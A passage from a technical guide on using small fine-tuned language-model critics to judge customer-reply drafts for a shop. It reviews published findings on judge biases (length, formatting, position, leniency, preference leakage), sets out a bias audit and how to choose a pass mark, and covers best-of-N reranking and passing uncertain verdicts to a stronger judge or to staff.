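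If the critic still falls short, the shop can train a new one from the original starting model on the new generator's drafts, then compare the two critics on set 3. The difference between their results is the shop's own RefreshAdvantage. If that difference is larger than the margin of error and the errors the new critic prevents are worth the work, it should replace the old critic once it has also passed the other sets. A shop that still uses the old generator for some messages can add old examples to the training data, though the shelf-life study didn't test such a mixture.

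Scores from before and after a change of critic also aren't directly comparable. If the average score rises from 3.9 to 4.2 in the month of the change, the drafts may have improved, or the new critic may give higher scores to work of the same quality. Scoring the same 100 drafts with both critics shows how much of the rise comes from the critic. Where retraining isn't practical, Huang and colleagues propose passing the critic's least confident verdicts to a stronger model.

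## Biases in critics' verdicts and how to test for them

A critic is biased when something unrelated to quality changes its verdict, such as when it prefers draft A because it is longer or comes first in the prompt. Overlooking the shop's postage rule, by contrast, is an ordinary error. Biases do more damage than scattered errors because they shift verdicts in the same direction every time, so judging more drafts doesn't average them out.

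To detect a bias, change only the irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, did this for 12 biases, starting from pairs of answers that people had already compared. To test biases of style, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the misleading feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger model then discarded any pair in which the better answer no longer seemed better. Each bias had roughly 300 to 500 pairs. The result is a flip rate:

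flip rate = (verdicts right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the change)

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Specific details | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 59.1% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 31.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 75.1% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 30.8% | 42.4% |
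| Selene 8B | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 25.9% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 15.9% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

A critic that guessed at random would have a flip rate of 50%, so the verdicts that change from wrong to right matter too. For Prometheus 2, 1,251 verdicts changed from right to wrong and only 352 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, a drop of only 2 points, so much of its flip rate may be noise. The filtering may also make the large models look somewhat better than they are, if the model used for filtering kept pairs that are easy for similar models.

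### Polished answers that are wrong

The starkest evidence of bias in small critics comes from LLMBar, a test that asks which of two answers follows an instruction. Its four adversarial sets pair a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better, for example because it is more fluent or more detailed. In the kettle case, the wrong answer might be a gracious, well-organised letter about repairs, sent to a customer who asked for a refund. Huang and colleagues tested four critics on these sets and on LLMBar's ordinary pairs:

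| Set of pairs | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | DeBERTa classifier | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 42.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 75.0% |

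Random guessing would score 50%, so a critic that scores 16.5% is systematically picking the wrong answer, about five times out of six. The GPTOut and Manual sets have fewer than 50 pairs each, so their figures could be off by up to 14 points, but that doesn't change the overall conclusion.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training models to write, since a model that has learned to produce fluent, wordy text may also rate it higher. DeBERTa, which doesn't generate text, did better than the critics on all four adversarial sets. But it was still below chance on three of them, so the training examples probably also contribute to the bias.

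Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, put most of the blame there. In the preference data used to train critics, GPT-4 wrote most of the winning answers, and its answers tend to be long. A critic can therefore do well in training by picking whichever answer sounds more like GPT-4. Their remedy is a set of 8,504 pairs in which most of the losing answers come from GPT-4:

1. For 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 changed a request into a similar but different one and answered that instead. The winner was a plainer answer to the original request, from a weaker model or an existing dataset.
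2. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The winner came from an existing dataset.
3. The researchers dropped any pair that both GPT-3.5 and a critic trained without this data already judged correctly. This step and the removal of badly generated answers cut about 60% of the material.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 268,000 existing preference examples, with and without the new pairs added. EvalBiasBench, in the table below, is their own set of 80 hand-made misleading pairs. The last column shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, averaged over three tests.

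| Model | LLMBar, adversarial sets | EvalBiasBench | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 23.4% | 18.1% | 67.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | 27.4% | 37.5% | 80.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 39.4% | 34.4% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 44.8% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, existing data | 63.7% | 66.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, existing data and OffsetBias | 76.3% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 86.9% | 85.9% |

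Adding OffsetBias, which increased the training data by only about 3%, brought an 8-billion-parameter critic almost level with GPT-4o on pairs of answers designed to mislead critics. Some of the gain came from the training data's similarity to the test data. OffsetBias's off-topic answers imitate the method used to create LLMBar's GPTInst set, and leaving them out lowered accuracy across all of LLMBar from 81.4% to 67.2%. OffsetBias raised accuracy less, from 73.7% to 77.9%, on MT-Bench's human judgements, which were not designed to mislead critics.

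Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples can create the opposite bias and recommend using it only alongside other data. A later experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests this can happen. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on pairs in which the worse answer had one of their 12 misleading features. The flip rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. It was 20.7% after the same training without those pairs and 20.5% after supervised fine-tuning with OffsetBias added.

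But the resulting critic was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the manipulated ones. Misleading features shouldn't make a pair easier to judge. The critic had probably learned to mark answers down for these features, which always helps in a test where only the worse answers have them. It could cause errors in real use, where the longer or more confident draft is sometimes better.

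### Position

In Park and colleagues' tests, swapping the two answers changed PandaLM's verdict on about 33% of pairs, Auto-J's on 20% and Prometheus 2's on 17%. Untuned Llama 3 8B changed its verdict on 35% and GPT-4o on 14%. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict on half. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no position bias in five newer prompted models. All five scored 0.04 or less, while four of them scored 0.40 to 0.76 for a preference for formatting. Position bias is therefore now mainly a concern with older or smaller judges.

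The position figures from Zhou and colleagues, in the first table, are harder to interpret because the better answer always came first in the original pair and second in the changed one. This order detects a preference for the first answer, but a critic that favours the second would seem almost immune. It also inflates the initial accuracy of a critic that leans towards the first answer. Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4% of these pairs before the swap, compared with an average of 75.8% over all the biases. A fair test puts the better answer first in half of the pairs.

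An obvious way to reduce position bias is to train the critic on every pair in both orders. When Park and colleagues left out the swapped copies, accuracy on LLMBar fell by 5 points, but verdicts remained about as consistent across orders on MT-Bench and became slightly more consistent on HHH Alignment. J1 targets the bias more directly by rewarding the critic for being right in both orders. However the critic was trained, the user can have it judge each pair in both orders, which is also how to measure consistent accuracy. If the two verdicts conflict, a program can add up their probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do in TrustJudge, or pass the pair to a person.

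### Length and formatting

Length was the strongest bias in JudgeLM and nearly the strongest in Auto-J. When the worse answer became the longer one, Auto-J changed almost three-quarters of its correct verdicts. In Park and colleagues' tests, accuracy began to fall once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one, so small differences in length may do little harm. A padding test therefore has to go past that point. It can lengthen the worse draft to about two and a half times the length of the better one by adding sentences that repeat what the draft already says. The tester should check that none of these sentences corrects the draft's mistake.

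Results for single answers are more reassuring. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges score answers from 1 to 10 before and after adding distractions such as padding. Three of the judges were critics of about 7 billion parameters. Most judges scored padded answers slightly lower than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78, and JudgeLM still gave the padded answers 8.80.

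However, the researchers chose the 50 questions whose original answers scored highest, so padding could hardly have raised the scores. A fairer test would pad mediocre answers, whose scores have room to rise. The test also didn't compare padded answers with better ones, so it doesn't contradict the results from pairwise comparisons.

Formatting affects even strong models' verdicts. *Judging the Judges* compared preferences for the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. People may reasonably have a mild preference for clear layout, so the gap between people and models measures the bias better than the models' preference alone. Among the small critics, Auto-J and Prometheus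 2 changed more than half of their correct verdicts when the worse answer had the nicer formatting.

A program can remove most formatting bias by stripping headings, bold type and bullet points from both drafts before the critic sees them. This is safe only if layout isn't one of the criteria. Length is harder to equalize without changing the content, so length bias has to be corrected in the training data. Prometheus's training set uses answers of similar length, which keeps the critic from learning that longer is better but doesn't teach it to reject a long, wrong answer.

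Verdicts can also be distorted when the prompt format differs from the one used in training. Zhu and colleagues found that versions of JudgeLM trained without reference answers judged poorly when given one, and the reverse was also true. They call this format bias, referring to the format of the prompt rather than of the answers.

### Harshness and leniency

A critic can rank drafts well and still be too strict or too generous with all of them. Annotators disliked the harshness of Prometheus's critiques, which Kim and colleagues suspect comes from training the model only to evaluate, leading it to look for something to improve in every answer.

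In *Judging the Judges*, which predates the formatting paper of the same title, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) estimated judges' severity from their verdicts on trivia answers. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability *P*₊. A *P*₊ above 0.5 means that the judge is lenient when it guesses. JudgeLM's *P*₊ was 0.19, while those of the seven general models listed with it ranged from 0.69 to 0.99.

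JudgeLM and the general model Mistral 7B show what this means in practice. They gave the right verdict about equally often, with *P*c at 0.68 and 0.70, but made opposite mistakes:

| Judge | *P*c | *P*₊ | Wrong answers passed: (1 − *P*c) × *P*₊ | Right answers rejected: (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*₊) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |

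If the main concern is sending bad replies, JudgeLM's overly severe judgments do less harm than lenient ones would. Part of its severity may come from the test, which asked for a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", although JudgeLM was trained to score two answers side by side. Not all critics are severe, so each one needs to be measured separately.

That measurement is the gap between the critic's average score and the staff's in the agreement check. Changing the pass mark corrects for the gap only if the gap is similar for good and bad drafts, so the shop should calculate it separately for each. Lowering the pass mark also makes it easier for poor drafts to pass, and empty or trivial text can sometimes pass even without that change.

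### Generators that share the critic's teacher

A critic trained on a teacher model's labels may favour generators that learned from the same teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and measured it with large general models as the judges:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests.
2. The researchers trained three copies of a small generator, each on one teacher's answers. They did this with Mistral 7B and again with Qwen2.5-14B.
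3. Each teacher then judged the generators against each other on two public sets of questions.

The preference leakage score compares how a generator does with its own teacher as judge and with the rival's teacher as judge. For generators A and B it is

½ × [ (*W*_A − *M*_A) / *M*_A + (*W*_B − *M*_B) / *M*_B ]

where *W*_A is generator A's win rate when its own teacher judges, and *M*_A is the average of its win rates from the two teachers. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when B's teacher does. Its average is 50%, so its own teacher's figure is 20% above average. The same is true of B, and the score is 20%.

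| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B generators | Qwen2.5-14B generators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini, but the formula can't show whether Gemini, the other judge or both are biased. If there are no ties, B's win rates are 100% minus A's, so both halves of the score reflect a single disagreement between two judges. The researchers' test against human labels is therefore more convincing. They had GPT-4 judge pairs in which one answer came from a related model, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other answer.

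For GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral generators, the score fell from 23.6% when the teacher and judge were the same model to 8.9% when they came from the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. The score also depended on how the generator was trained. Generators that learned only from a teacher's preferences between answers, through direct preference optimisation, scored 5.2%.

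Much of the preference seems to come from style. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Describing the problem in the judge's prompt didn't help. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap from 17.8 points to 7.3.

None of these judges was a small critic. The closest evidence comes from a chain in which one small model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training answers for another. The leakage score was still 19.3% to 22.3%, so a teacher's preferences can pass through an intermediate model. Prometheus, which learned from GPT-4 what a good answer looks like, may plausibly favour generators that also learned from GPT-4, but this study doesn't test that.

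The kettle shop faces the greatest risk when it uses the critic to choose between two generators. It should find out which models supplied each generator's training data and have staff judge a sample of the output pairs. If the critic's mistakes favour the related generator far more often than the other, the shop shouldn't use the critic to choose between them.

### Are fine-tuned critics less biased than prompted models?

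Xu and colleagues, who built FARE, cite earlier evidence that critics trained on large, varied datasets are more robust to common biases than prompted models. Whether this holds depends on the bias and on the model used for comparison.

The evidence for the claim is strongest for position bias. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on existing preference data raised the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped from 64.9% to 79.5%, and adding OffsetBias raised it above GPT-4o's. Selene also had a lower overall flip rate than its base model, Llama 3.1 8B (23.9% against 31.6%). This difference overstates Selene's advantage, because the misleading features lowered both models' accuracy by about 14 points.

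In most comparisons, fine-tuned critics were no better than general models at resisting the influence of polish. Prometheus 2 did worse on LLMBar's adversarial sets than untuned Llama 3 8B, and the four critics from 2023 did far worse than GPT-4. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, FARE-8B was no better than Qwen3-8B, and FARE-20B beat its own starting model by only 0.6 points (90.5% against 89.9%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models resist bias better than fine-tuned critics do. Their evidence partly reflects differences in age and size, since the critics with the highest flip rates started from older models, and Selene and Qwen3-8B performed about equally well.

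Training a critic on people's labels instead of a teacher model's doesn't remove bias either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that such critics inherit the annotators' biases and inconsistencies. The contents of a critic's training data therefore matter more than whether the critic was fine-tuned. A buyer should ask whether the data included wrong answers that look good, and should test the critic whatever the answer.

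### A small audit

The shop can test for the main biases with 200 pairs of drafts for which staff have agreed on the better one. The better draft should come first in 100 of them. The critic judges every pair five times:

1. as it stands
2. again, with nothing changed except the random seed
3. with the two drafts swapped
4. in the original order, with the worse draft padded to about two and a half times the length of the better one
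5. in the original order, with headings, bold type and bullet points added to the worse draft but no change to its wording

The repeat run measures how often verdicts change by chance, which matters for a critic that runs at a temperature of 1.0. A local model can write the padding so that customers' messages stay in the shop, and staff should check that the worse draft is still worse after padding. At ten seconds each, the 1,000 verdicts take just under three hours on a laptop.

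Suppose the critic is right on 150 of the 200 pairs in the first run, and the other runs turn out like this:

| Run | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9 | 8 | 6% | 74.5% |
| Swapped | 24 | 14 | 16% | 70.0% |
| Padded | 48 | 5 | 32% | 53.5% |
| Reformatted | 15 | 10 | 10% | 72.5% |

The flip rate is a share of the 150 verdicts that were right at first. Zhou and colleagues calculate its 95% range with the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual margin of error for small rates:

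( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *n* = 150 and *z* = 1.96, the range is 25% to 40% for padding and 6% to 16% for reformatting. To check whether the changes favour one direction, they use McNemar's test, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of verdicts that changed each way:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is unlikely to be chance. Padding gives 42² / 53, or about 33, so the length bias is real, and it brings the critic close to random guessing. Reformatting gives 0.64, and its flip rate is not far above the repeat run's, so there is no clear sign of a formatting bias, though a test on 200 pairs could miss a small one.

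The better draft comes first in only half of the pairs, so a preference for the first position corrects some verdicts and spoils others. For the swapped run, the shop should therefore count how often the critic chose the first position both times among the 38 pairs whose winner changed. If it did so in 30 and chose the second position both times in 8, the test gives 11.6, which indicates a clear preference for the first position. The repeat run changed 17 verdicts, so chance may still explain almost half of the 38 changes. The critic was right in both orders on 126 pairs, or 63%.

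In this example, the shop should judge every pair in both orders and train the critic on padded losing drafts. Until it has retrained the critic, it can have a person judge any pair in which one draft is more than twice as long as the other. It should also run a general model through the same audit before deciding to retrain.

To test a critic that scores single drafts, the shop can pad and reformat 200 drafts that staff would hold back, then count how many rise to the passing score. That count matters more than the average change. With a passing score of 4, a bad draft that rises from 3 to 4 gets sent, while one that rises from 1 to 2 is still held back.

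Padded drafts are artificial, and the shop's generator may never write anything like them, so the unedited pairs provide a more natural check. Suppose the better draft is the longer one in 90 of the 200 pairs, and the critic is right on 78 of those (87%) but on only 72 of the other 110 (65%). The critic already favours longer drafts when nothing has been padded. If retraining reverses the gap, so that the critic is less accurate when the better draft is longer, it has learned to penalise length, and the next round of training needs more pairs in which the longer draft is better.

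## Filtering answers and training data with a critic

Once a team has measured its critic's errors and biases, it can work out what will happen when a program acts on the critic's verdicts. The simplest such program is a filter, which sends the drafts that the critic passes and holds back the rest.

### Setting a pass mark

Suppose a critic passes 80% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. If *g* is the share of drafts that are good before filtering, the share that are good afterwards is

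0.8*g* / (0.8*g* + 0.3(1 − *g*))

For 100 drafts this gives:

| Good drafts before filtering | Kept: good / bad | Share of kept drafts that are good | Discarded: good / bad | Share of discarded drafts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 / 12 | 80% | 12 / 28 | 30% |
| 90 | 72 / 3 | 96% | 18 / 7 | 72% |

The critic is equally accurate in both rows. Most of the drafts it discards from the weaker generator are bad. It still catches 7 of the better generator's 10 bad drafts, but 72% of the drafts it discards from that generator are good, so a person who reviewed them all would find nothing wrong with most of them.

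Wrongly discarding a draft matters less if the generator can write another. But a generator that misinterprets an unusual message may keep writing bad drafts until one passes. If the critic catches 70% of bad drafts and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one of five bad drafts passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The program should therefore stop after two or three attempts and give the message to a person.

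The shop can choose its pass mark from the 300 drafts that staff have already judged, 240 good and 60 bad. The counts for a pass mark of 4 come from the earlier example. Suppose those at the neighbouring marks are as follows:

| Pass mark | Good drafts sent | Good drafts held back | Bad drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 236 | 4 | 35 |
| 4 | 225 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 150 | 90 | 4 |

Raising the mark from 4 to 5 stops 14 more bad drafts and holds back 75 more good ones. That is worthwhile if sending a bad reply harms the shop more than 75/14, or about 5.4, times as much as holding back a good one. Raising it from 3 to 4 is worthwhile if that ratio is above 11/17, or about 0.65. A shop that puts the ratio at 3 should therefore use a mark of 4, and one that puts it at 10 should use a mark of 5.

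The best pass mark also depends on what share of the generator's drafts are good. If that share is 92% instead of 80%, raising the mark from 4 to 5 stops about 19 bad drafts in every 1,000 and holds back 288 good ones. With the same critic, raising the mark is then worthwhile only if passing a bad draft does at least about 15 times as much harm as holding back a good one, up from 5.4 times.

The mark that looks best on a sample does so partly by luck, so the shop should choose it on half of the drafts and check it on the other half. Small counts are also unreliable. If 4 of 60 drafts are bad, the measured rate is 6.7%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 16%.

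### Choosing the best of several answers

In reranking, also called best-of-N, the generator writes several answers, and the system keeps the one that the critic ranks highest. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten critics of 7 to 70 billion parameters do this with answers from eight generators. Its benchmark, JETTS, has eight sets of questions in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

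The generator wrote ten answers to each question. It wrote one greedily, always picking the most probable next token, and the other nine with some randomness. Critics that could compare pairs judged every pair in both orders, which took 90 calls per question. An answer got one point for winning in both orders and half a point if the two verdicts conflicted, and the answer with the most points won.

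The researchers measured the benefit as helpfulness:

*h* = (*p*_critic − *p*_greedy) / (*p*_best − *p*_greedy)

Here *p*_critic is the average result of the answers the critic chose, *p*_greedy is the average for the greedy answers, and *p*_best is the average if the best of the ten answers were always chosen. A helpfulness of 0 means the critic's choices were no better than the greedy answers, and 1 means the critic always chose the best of the ten.

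For example, Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answers were right for 24.70% of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. At least one of its ten answers was right for 53.47% of the problems. Skywork-Critic 70B chose a right answer for 29.83%, a gain of 5.13 points out of a possible 28.77, so its helpfulness was 0.18.

These are the averages over all question sets and generators. The last column is for a search that builds an answer step by step:

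| Model | Reranking | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge 70B (larger critic) | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B (larger critic) | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| Best reward model for whole answers | 0.113 | – |
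| Reward model for single steps, 7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

Random choice scores below zero because sampled answers tend to be worse than greedy ones. Prometheus 2 7B chose better than chance, but taking the greedy answer without running the critic would have given better results. The best small critics achieved about 4% of the gain that a perfect choice would have.

Training a critic to resist bias didn't guarantee success either. The OffsetBias critic, trained on pairs in which the polished answer is wrong, scored slightly below zero. Two answers from the same generator usually look alike, so a critic has to find the actual error. This may also explain why the two Skywork critics are far apart here but only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, a popular test whose pairs come from different generators. A team that plans to rerank should test its critic on answers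 from one generator.

#### Results by task

Critics helped most with instruction following, helped somewhat with mathematics, and mostly did harm in programming. These are averages, and results differed between question sets of the same kind. Pairwise comparison helped on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems), but not on CHAMP, which also contains competition problems.

Critics improved instruction following on only one of the two question sets, AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers. They didn't help on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instruction. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the critics and GPT-4 Turbo rating the same kinds of answers highly. For the kettle shop, this suggests using an ordinary program to check firm rules, such as including the order number.

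In mathematics, critics did better when they were large compared with the generator, but in programming, size made no difference. An 8-billion-parameter critic choosing among a 70-billion-parameter generator's math answers made the results worse on average.

An untuned Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a critic, chose answers about as good as those from greedy decoding. Fine-tuned critics of similar size were clearly better than it at instruction following and moderately better at mathematics, but worse at programming. Prompts written for mathematics or programming didn't eliminate the differences between tasks.

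#### Tied top scores

Scoring each answer separately takes 10 calls instead of 90, but it worked less well on almost every question set. The critics were too lenient. They often gave many of the ten answers a 4 or 5, and the most lenient critic gave all ten the same high score.

If three answers tie for the top score and two are right, picking one at random gives a right answer two times out of three. Across the benchmark, results ranged from very poor to nearly perfect depending on which tied answer one assumed the program would pick. Anyone who reranks answers by score should therefore count how often answers share the top score, and compare the leading ones in pairs if ties are common.

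#### Majority vote

When a question has a short final answer, a program can pick the most common answer without a critic. No critic in JETTS reliably beat this method. On GSM8K, only the two 70-billion-parameter critics in the table improved on it substantially, and only for weak generators. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B did, and only for small and medium-sized generators.

The shop can count the decisions in its letters this way, though not the letters themselves. If eight of ten drafts offer a prepaid label and two ask the customer to pay, the shop can discard the two and use the critic to choose among the rest by tone. This fails if most drafts contradict the policy, so the shop still needs to check them against it.

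#### Step-by-step search

A critic can also guide an answer while the generator is writing it. In the beam search that Zhou and colleagues tested, each line of a solution or program counts as one step:

1. The generator writes ten possible first lines.
2. The critic ranks them and the program keeps the best five.
3. The generator writes two continuations of each, which makes ten again.
4. The ranking and writing repeat for up to ten steps, and the critic then picks the final answer from those that remain.

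This uses several times as many verdicts as reranking and produced almost no gain with the small critics. Few critics have been trained to judge unfinished answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score single steps in mathematics did better than any critic, including the 70-billion-parameter ones.

The researchers also had the generator finish each partial answer before the critic judged it. In mathematics this helped seven of the ten critics and slightly hurt three, while in programming it helped five and hurt five. Critics that were good at reranking tended to benefit. Since a critic's reranking result predicts its search result fairly well, a team can test reranking first and skip the search if the critic reranks poorly.

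### Why FARE-20B did much better

FARE-20B is an exception to these poor results. Xu and colleagues tested it on the JETTS answers, where it chose among ten Llama 3.1 8B answers to each MATH problem. It picked a correct answer for 50.83% of the problems, while majority vote did so for 33.08%. At least one of the ten answers was correct for 53.47% of the problems, so FARE-20B picked a correct answer about 95% of the time when there was one.

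Converting the published results to the helpfulness scale shows where this success comes from. All the rows are for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, and MBPP+ and BigCodeBench are programming tests:

| Model | MATH | CHAMP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, untuned, with critique | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| FARE-20B, with critique | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| FARE-20B, verdict only | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
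| FARE-8B, verdict only | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The first two rows show that training added 0.69 to the result of FARE-20B's starting model, gpt-oss-20B, on MATH, but only 0.08 to 0.22 on the other tests. CHAMP is also mathematics, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that FARE's training data included problems from MATH and answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The critic probably hadn't seen the test problems, because the researchers had screened out overlaps, but it had learned from similar problems and from the same generator's mistakes, so the MATH result is close to an in-domain one.

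The scores in the other columns better indicate performance on unfamiliar material, and they are still good. Much of this is due to the starting model, since the untuned gpt-oss-20B already did better than the older critics' averages on JETTS. FARE's training also concentrated on questions with right and wrong answers, while the older critics learned mainly to judge chat.

A strong generator leaves less room for improvement. With answers from Qwen2.5-72B, FARE-20B's helpfulness was still 0.86 on MATH, but only 0.16 to 0.25 on the other three tests, and FARE-8B's was slightly negative on two of them. FARE-20B improved on the greedy answer for all the generators and question sets reported, though in one case the improvement was one problem out of 1,319 (from 95.68% to 95.75%).

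FARE's results also omit both of JETTS's instruction-following sets, so they provide little evidence about customer letters. For open-ended answers, the most encouraging evidence comes from general models that had a detailed rubric for every question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had generators write 4 to 40 answers to each medical or scientific question. Two untuned models, gpt-oss-20B and the slightly larger Qwen3-30B, then chose the best. Their choices scored higher than a single answer in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 answers and 17.2 points with 40.

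A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, graded the chosen answers, and the test scores are based on the same kind of rubric. The models therefore chose answers by nearly the same standard as the grader, which helps explain the large gains. A shop is in a similar position if its staff have written down what a good refund reply must contain, though its critic will improve only what that rubric mentions.

The same study tried beam search, and the results depended heavily on the generator. With gpt-oss-20B guiding the search and 20 continuations at each step, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 26.4 to 44.9 on medical questions, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 55.1 to 51.0 on scientific ones.

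### Passing uncertain verdicts on

A critic's mistakes matter less if another judge checks the cases it is least sure about. In CascadedEval, a system built by Huang and colleagues, the critic judges every case, a program estimates the critic's confidence in each verdict, and GPT-4 judges the least confident cases again.

The estimate starts from the probabilities that the critic gives to each possible next token *v* as it writes a verdict of *T* tokens:

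*SE* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

This is the average entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. If the critic gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy at that point is 0.33. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. The researchers then subtract the value that the critic's starting model gives for the same text:

*SE*_cal = *SE*(critic) − *SE*(starting model)

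The subtraction is meant to isolate the confidence that comes from training as a critic.

As printed, a high value means that the critic is uncertain, but the paper treats high values as a sign of confidence. The safest way to check which direction is right is to sort some labelled drafts by the value and see at which end the critic is more accurate.

These are the results for JudgeLM 7B when GPT-4 rejudged the less confident half:

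| Test | JudgeLM alone | With half sent to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is safer | 82.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's test | 82.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's test | 68.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's test | 45.3% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

The system came within 1.4 points of GPT-4 at half the cost. Much of that gain would come from sending GPT-4 a random half of the cases, which would bring the average to about 74.3%, midway between the two models. Choosing the cases by confidence added about 3 points. The figures for Auto-J are very similar.

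The subtraction seems optional. On the half that each method rated more confident, the critics' average accuracy with and without it differed by at most half a point. Without it, the shop doesn't have to run a second model.

#### Who takes the difficult cases

Sending half the drafts to GPT-4 also sends half the customers' messages to OpenAI, which defeats the purpose of a local critic. A larger local model avoids that. At 5 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter critic takes up about 44 GB, which fits on a well-equipped workstation. It would be slow, but it would judge only some of the drafts.

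The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. In JETTS, the 70-billion-parameter versions of SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic scored 0.171 and 0.177 for helpfulness, against 0.035 and 0.039 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. But each critic judged every answer, so the results don't show how a larger critic does on the cases that are hard for a smaller one. Both sizes of each critic were also trained on the same data, so they may make the same mistakes. A newer general model of moderate size is another candidate.

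A person could also judge the difficult cases, which Huang and colleagues suggest but leave for future work. The critic made 33 errors on the shop's own 300 drafts. To estimate the benefit, the shop can sort those drafts by the critic's confidence and count the errors in the least confident fifth. If those 60 drafts contain 18 of the 33 errors, having staff read them would raise accuracy from 89% to 95%. Reading 60 drafts at random would catch about 7 errors and raise accuracy to about 91%.

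Confidence scores can't reveal a critic's mistakes when the critic gives wrong verdicts with high confidence. For example, a critic that has learned to prefer long answers may approve a long, wrong one with high confidence. Staff should therefore also read a few high-confidence verdicts every week.
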